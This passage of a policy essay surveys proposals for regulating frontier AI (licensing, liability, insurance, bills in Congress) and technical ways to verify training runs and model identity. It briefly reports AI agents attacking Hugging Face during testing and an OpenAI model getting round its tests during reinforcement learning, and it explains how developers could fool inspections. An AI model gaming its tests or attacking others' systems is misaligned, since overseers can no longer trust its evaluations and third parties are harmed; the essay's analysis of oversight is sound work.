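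A regulator may also be lax. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and an outside company failed to check their work properly. A developer with several successful models could easily assume that its next one is safe too.

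The most ambitious American plan for licensing comes from Representative Pramila Jayapal, who has published a framework but not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter and renew it every ten years. Its executives would sign safety statements every quarter under penalty of perjury, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Personal liability would make executives more careful about what they sign. But a vote in Congress on each company's right to exist would give politicians a lot of power to reward friends and punish critics.

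### Liability

A company that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent that damage, even if no regulator has thought of the danger. Ordinary negligence law requires the victim to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes the company pay however careful it was.

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters a great deal for systems that nobody can predict. If a developer followed the best practice of the day and its agents still broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would probably bear the loss under negligence law, but the developer would bear it under strict liability. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to look for better precautions than the industry's usual ones, but it might discourage useful products whose risks are hard to insure.

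Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. The law professor Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Suppose a company worth $1.3 trillion, about Anthropic's value when it sold shares, runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most $1.3 trillion, so its expected loss is $1.3 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk, although spending up to $10 billion would be worthwhile for society.

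Gabriel Weil, another law professor, has proposed that when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts should add damages for the larger risk the company took. The company would pay for that risk while it still had the money. The attack on Hugging Face might be such a case, since the damage was small compared with what 700 agents might have done elsewhere. Thomas objects that somebody would have to define a near miss and put a price on it, either in a statute that would soon be out of date or through years of court decisions.

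Victims also can't sue over harm they don't know about. The victims Anthropic contacted in July couldn't have sued if the company had said nothing. Liability therefore depends on compulsory reporting as much as fines do.

### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require frontier developers to insure against the harm they might cause. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to inspect its customers. Hartford Steam Boiler, for example, began in 1866 to send engineers to examine the boilers it insured, and it refused to cover dangerous ones. Insurance would also make developers pay for risk now, through higher premiums, instead of through a lawsuit that might never come.

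Insurers improve safety only if they can tell careful customers from careless ones and bear enough of the loss to care. Customers also mustn't be able to go without insurance or switch to an insurer that asks fewer questions.

According to Thomas, cybersecurity insurers failed for decades to make their customers safer because they couldn't measure risk well. Data about attacks was secret, hard to interpret and soon out of date. Insurers have done better in recent years by insisting on basic precautions such as prompt software updates. He concludes that insurance can reduce the worst practices, but that frontier AI also needs someone to identify the best ones.

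The size of the possible loss is another difficulty. Private insurers cover an American nuclear plant for $500 million, which Thomas notes is less than the cover on a single airliner. If an accident costs more, federal law makes every reactor operator contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. This gives each operator a financial interest in the others' safety. AI developers could share losses in the same way, which might lead them to watch each other more closely.

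Trout, who works for an AI insurer, recommends requiring developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine harm. He would encourage a specialist insurer or one that the developers own jointly, and would forbid a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. This would meet some of the conditions, but the insurer still wouldn't know how likely a catastrophe is. With no past catastrophes to learn from, it would have to base its premiums on the same uncertain tests that everyone else relies on.

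### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 combined several of these ideas. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists his principles for a federal law:

1. A developer would assess the risks whenever it started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or the training and internal use of a model, through a defined legal process.
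3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help to build its successors.
5. The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The wait in the fourth principle would last 60 to 90 days. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and would let a qualified agency extend it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that, under the fifth principle, the government could stop the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

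These principles would apply to internal models, which current laws barely cover, and would let officials stop a model before it did any damage. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He would keep existing liability, so obeying the new rules wouldn't protect a company from a lawsuit. But he wants companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, so victims would bear the cost of accidents that reasonable care couldn't prevent.

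Altman and Brockman's memo of the same day was much less specific. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offers a starting point for shared safety standards but names no law, regulator or penalty. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes OpenAI's idea as a limit on AI's intelligence that would rise gradually as safety methods improved. That limit would be another voluntary commitment unless someone set and enforced it.

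Amodei's essay also differs from what his company had been lobbying for. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic privately offered lawmakers in October. The bill would have overridden some state laws. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers could have paid their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

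Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI liked the essay but thought that Anthropic should be "judged on the basis of its actions". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Bullock's view that the October draft was the only federal bill the company had promoted. Amodei has promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. Anthropic could easily show that he means it by publicly supporting a bill that would put it at some disadvantage.

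### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills on frontier AI by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

| | Who tests | How the government could stop a model | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release | Limits on the pace of development; liability for what models do to third parties |
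| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | A full licensing system |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers | The government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest bill. It would let the government's testing centre limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others, a description that fits the attack on Hugging Face well. The bill includes civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). One of its sponsors is a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

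A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with $70 billion in annual revenue takes in about $190 million a day, so it could still profit from defying an order if the fine were the only cost.

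Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill probably wouldn't have applied to that attack. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and one of the two models was never for sale.

### The case against these laws

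David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is most persuasive against licensing. Getting a licence takes lawyers, evaluators and months of waiting, which would burden a challenger more than a company with $100 billion. The leading developers would help to write the tests, because few other people know how. Officials used to the developers' methods might then distrust a newcomer's, even if they were better. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, adds that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

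Amodei answers the worry about officials by proposing a defined legal process, which would let a company challenge an arbitrary decision. Thomas points out that training a frontier model already costs billions, so the cost of following safety rules won't be what keeps a newcomer out. This is a good reply for now, but it would weaken if training got much cheaper and the rules still applied.

The companies' lobbying also suggests a different kind of capture from the one Sacks fears. Anthropic's October draft would have set a high bar for intervention and displaced some state laws. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Brockman, helps fund a political group that wants federal law to override state AI laws. A weak federal law that prevented stronger ones would suit the large developers better than strict rules, even though strict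 rules might also burden their competitors.

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that the cost of complying with 50 sets of state rules would fall most heavily on small businesses, and that some might withdraw from states where compliance was too hard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his argument and two replies. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, so that one national standard would satisfy most states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to stopping states from acting for even three years, because that is "a lifetime in AI".

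Most safety rules for frontier models wouldn't apply directly to small firms. The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that cost over $100 million to train. If the company offers a system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. These limits protect startups, but they could leave out a dangerous model made by a company that had not yet sold much.

Competition with China is a harder objection. American law can't slow Chinese developers, and Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. If an American company produced three major models a year and had to wait 90 days before using each one for research, it would spend about nine months of the year without the use of its newest model. Its staff could keep working with older models, so it wouldn't lose nine months of progress, but it could lose much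 of its lead. The most powerful systems might then belong to an authoritarian government that had no such rules.

Amodei replies that America can slow China down too. He wants to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centres, and protect American models from theft. The Business Times reports that he and OpenAI support three export bills, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Thezvi thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei says.

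This reply depends on a government that enforces its export controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. Until November, the department did not address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. The China objection is therefore a good argument for passing export controls together with a speed limit. It is a weaker argument against any safety law, since most of the proposed duties, such as reporting incidents, would hardly slow developers down.

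Other critics think Amodei's plan is far too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says it would let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models one at a time can't work, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do. They say companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, a licence could be worse than none, because it would reassure people without good reason.

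A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the government had comprehensive rules. TechRadar reports that the government could break up companies that violated the ban and that executives could go to prison for decades. Such penalties would deter most executives, because the company's profits would not make up for years in prison.

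Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He cites the risk that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, the benefits that people would lose, and his belief that companies can build it safely. Thezvi notes that Amodei doesn't explain this belief, which is the point his critics dispute. A ban also requires a way to measure when a model has become superintelligent. If the tests are as unreliable as Westover and Sheffield think, a regulator could miss that moment too. The temporary pause on advanced development would avoid some of this difficulty by stopping companies well before their models reached that point.

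### The votes

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans to pass even a law that President Trump was willing to sign. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything that passed.

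Some Republicans support the bills, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus among lawmakers on the core ideas or on whether federal law should override state law. Public opinion is clearer, since 64% of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast.

SAFE would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If it became law in January 2027, developers would not have to follow most of its rules until July 2028.

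## Could technical proof make trust unnecessary?

SAFE would allow a limit on the pace of AI development, but a limit is useful only if somebody can tell when a company exceeds it. Foreign rivals need to know too. Chinese officials are unlikely to take the Commerce Department's word that American laboratories have slowed down, and Americans would be just as wary of Chinese assurances. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove three things to someone who trusts neither a company nor its government: how much computing power the company used, whether a training run followed declared rules, and which model gave a particular answer.

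Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how inspectors could use those chips to check the training as well. The proposed system still has several unsolved problems.

### Checking a training run

The scheme has five steps:

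1. During training, each chip holds a piece of the model's weights. At random moments, software built into the chip freezes it briefly, copies that piece into the developer's storage and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short code that works as a fingerprint, because nobody can feasibly find different weights that give the same one. The chip saves the hash where the developer can't alter it.
2. The developer keeps a training record, which contains the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and copies of all the weights at regular intervals. It gives the inspector only hashes of this record. These commit it to one version without revealing its secrets.
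3. The inspector picks chips at random from a register of who owns them, examines them for tampering and collects their fingerprints.
4. The developer loads the real record onto a small group of computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The inspector checks that the record matches the hashes and accounts for the fingerprints. She then picks parts of it at random and repeats the training, starting from one saved copy of the weights to see whether it leads to the next.
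5. If the record seems genuine, the inspector uses it to check whether the run obeyed the rules, such as a cap on computing power or a ban on certain data.

The moments in the first step must be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights onto the chip just before each one.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so the inspector repeats only a random sample of its parts. If a share f of the parts is false and she checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one false part is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. When 1% of the record is false, 300 checks catch at least one false part about 95% of the time. If the record has 100,000 parts of equal size, those checks take 0.3% of the original computing power.

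| Share of the record that is false | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The assumptions behind this arithmetic are much safer here than in tests of a model's behaviour. The inspector can ensure her sample is random, and the developer must commit to its record before learning which parts she will check. Unlike a model's behaviour, a record also can't change in response to being examined.

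Random checks are weakest against small falsifications. If a developer falsified one part in 100,000, 300 checks would miss it 99.7% of the time. That matters if brief secret training is enough to give a model a dangerous skill.

The inspector can use the same formula to work out how many chips to examine. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 314 of them for a year on a secret training run that exceeds a legal limit. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, a chip in the secret run has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. About 0.3% of the company's chips therefore hold evidence at any time, and Shavit calculates that examining 771 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching the company. Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips.

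This might let outsiders verify a pause they currently can't see, such as Anthropic's delay to pretraining. Regular chip inspections could also stop company A, in the earlier example, from racing in secret for long enough to benefit.

But chips make tiny rounding errors that can vary from run to run, so even an honest rerun drifts from the original, and the inspector has to accept a near match. Researchers have forged records that passed earlier versions of this check. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, but he leaves a provably secure method to future work.

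A developer could make forgery harder by committing to its training data before the run starts. This is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during the run. OpenAI's research model learned to get around its tests during reinforcement learning, so inspectors would particularly want to check this kind of training.

The inspector also has to know about all the chips. Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023, so governments could plausibly count new ones as they leave the factory. But companies had already bought hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features. Scientists also use similar chips for work such as climate modelling, and there was no reliable way to distinguish that work from AI training. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, and inspectors could check only the rest.

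### Proving which model gave an answer

An evaluator may test one model while the company's customers get another. A cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model) would expose the switch. The company first publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights. It then sends an answer with a proof that those weights produce it from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or owning expensive chips.

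Straight lines can illustrate the idea behind such proofs. Two different lines cross at most once, so if a company claims that its line is the same as yours, you can pick one of two billion points at random and compare the lines' heights. If the lines differ, their heights at that point will almost certainly differ too. The proof systems turn a model's whole calculation into more complicated curves, which behave in much the same way. One false step changes the curve almost everywhere, so a few random checks expose it, whereas sampling a training record can easily miss a small falsification.

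Until recently such proofs were far too slow. In February, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) wrote that the proofs "remain infeasible for use for large models". In early November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a free prototype built with researchers at two universities and the company StarkWare. The developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one Nvidia H100 chip can process about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second, and that an ordinary processor can check a proof in about 20 seconds. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, while FlashProve would need about nine seconds at its reported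 speed.

Producing a proof with FlashProve still takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens at once, or several hundred words. Anthropic hasn't announced any plan to use it for Claude.

A bigger obstacle is that the proof covers a slightly different model from the one customers normally use. In ordinary inference, chips add up fractions, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, so FlashProve uses a version of the model that works in whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared this version with 192 replies from ordinary inference. Every reply had at least one token that differed from the whole-number version's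 first choice. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that a company switched models. To prove its answers exactly, a company would have to serve customers the whole-number version.

The whole-number version of a model may be slightly worse than the original. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a rival system and measures the difference. The whole-number version of one model with 32 billion weights chose the same next token as the original 86% of the time. On two larger sets of questions, the whole-number versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals.

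Sable can prove an entire reply of up to 16,384 tokens, including the random choices that models usually make between likely words. FlashProve doesn't check those choices and by default checks only one token of a reply. But Sable's proofs leak information about the model's weights, and roughly 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model completely. Sable therefore suits auditors of open models, whereas FlashProve was built to keep the weights hidden.

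A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as much computing as the answer and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. That is too much to spend on every answer, but an auditor needs only a sample. If a company secretly used a different model for 1% of its answers, proofs of 300 random answers would catch it about 95% of the time and cost about $19. Even if a frontier model cost a thousand times as much to check, a company with billions in revenue could afford $19,000. But the company would have to use whole-number arithmetic for every answer, because it couldn't know in advance which ones the auditor would pick.

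A checker who has the model's weights can use a method that takes much less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the same text through her own copy of the model and compares the results with the fingerprint to see whether they are close enough. In the paper's tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. The method suits an evaluator inside the company, but customers can't use it if the weights are secret.

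### Attestation by chips

Attestation relies on hardware instead of a mathematical proof. A chip computes a hash of the software it is running and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved software. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, modern processors and some AI chips already have this feature. Attestation adds little to the computation needed for an answer because the chip runs the model as usual.

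AI companies have their own reasons to adopt this kind of technology. Anthropic presents related tools in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* as a way to protect its model weights and its users' data. A company also benefits if it can detect an employee or intruder who has tampered with its models.

The company under suspicion usually controls the building where the chips are, so it could tamper with them. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, attestation on the H100 isn't meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Shavit thinks anyone with unlimited physical access can defeat such protections, though most attacks would leave damage that an inspector could find later. Attestation is therefore much stronger when combined with surprise inspections.

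*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms, including these, for monitoring AI models in use, verifying claims about them and enforcing rules. Companies already sell or use the technology underlying 15 of them, but that doesn't mean a regulator could rely on it. None was rated adequate against a government that ran the model itself and was determined to cheat. Ansari assigned the ratings himself, but a second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed with him on five.

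Attestation seems to add least when a company regulates itself. Somebody has to decide which software is acceptable, keep the list of valid signatures and act when a check fails. If the company does all this, outsiders still have to trust it. Ansari notes that countries could set up shared certification authorities by agreement.

| Method | What it can show | Extra cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
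| Chip fingerprints and training records | A training run followed declared rules | Brief pauses, storage and repeating a sample of the run | Design from 2023 with open research problems |
| FlashProve | Particular weights produced a token or reply | 72 to 94 times the normal chip time | Research prototype |
| Sable | Particular weights produced a whole reply | 41 to 50 times the normal computing time | Research prototype, suited to open models |
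| *TOPLOC* | A particular model very probably produced a reply | Small | Tested, but the checker needs the weights |
| Attestation | A chip is running approved software | Small | Available on some chips |

### Safe materials and safe models

Advocates of these methods often compare them with nuclear safeguards. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure a country's uranium and plutonium, compare the results with its records, and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could check ten million AI chips worldwide for training runs of around 10²⁵ operations, while the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

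Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over AI inspectors because the amount of material they need to watch for stays the same. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, while the computing power needed for a dangerous model shrinks as training methods improve. Plutonium is also hard to copy, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights without leaving any trace on the chips that trained it.

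Even with nuclear material, inspectors can accurately count everything a country declares and still miss a secret weapons programme. Iraq ran one before the Gulf War of 1991 while inspectors were checking its declared material. An AI company could similarly give inspectors a flawless record of one training run and carry out another on chips they didn't know about.

Safeguards against bomb-making do not show that a reactor is safe. Inspectors were monitoring Japan's nuclear material when the reactors at Fukushima melted down. Similarly, a genuine training record shows what a developer did, not how the resulting model will behave. In one training run, OpenAI unwittingly rewarded agents for getting round its tests. A perfect proof of that run would have confirmed only that the company followed its own procedure. An inspector who read the record might have noticed the problem, but she would have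 needed the same judgement as any other evaluator.

Proof of a model's identity is limited in a similar way. It could confirm that customers are getting the model METR tested, which would make METR's work more useful. But it can't show that METR's tests were good enough, or that the model will behave the same way with different software around it. Changing that software made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3.

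Technical proof still requires trusting people. Attestation depends on the chip maker's keys, and a chip maker might hide a back door or have to give a government access. This would worry a Chinese inspector who had to rely on chips designed by Nvidia, an American company that signed the White House Accord. Open designs that both sides can examine would help, but both would still need to know that the factory followed the design. Cryptographic proofs don't depend on the hardware, but somebody has to check the software. Anthropic's team used a formal proof assistant to verify FlashProve's protocol, but Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the working code match.

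Inspectors could take bribes, leak secrets or miss signs of tampering. The people who write the rules matter even more. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's hope that its work could help with "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", but people would still have to decide how fast is too fast. The European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari points out that a developer might match the abilities of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁴, by letting the smaller model think for longer or try many times. An inspector could prove that the developer had stayed well below the threshold, even though the model was as capable as those the threshold was meant to catch.
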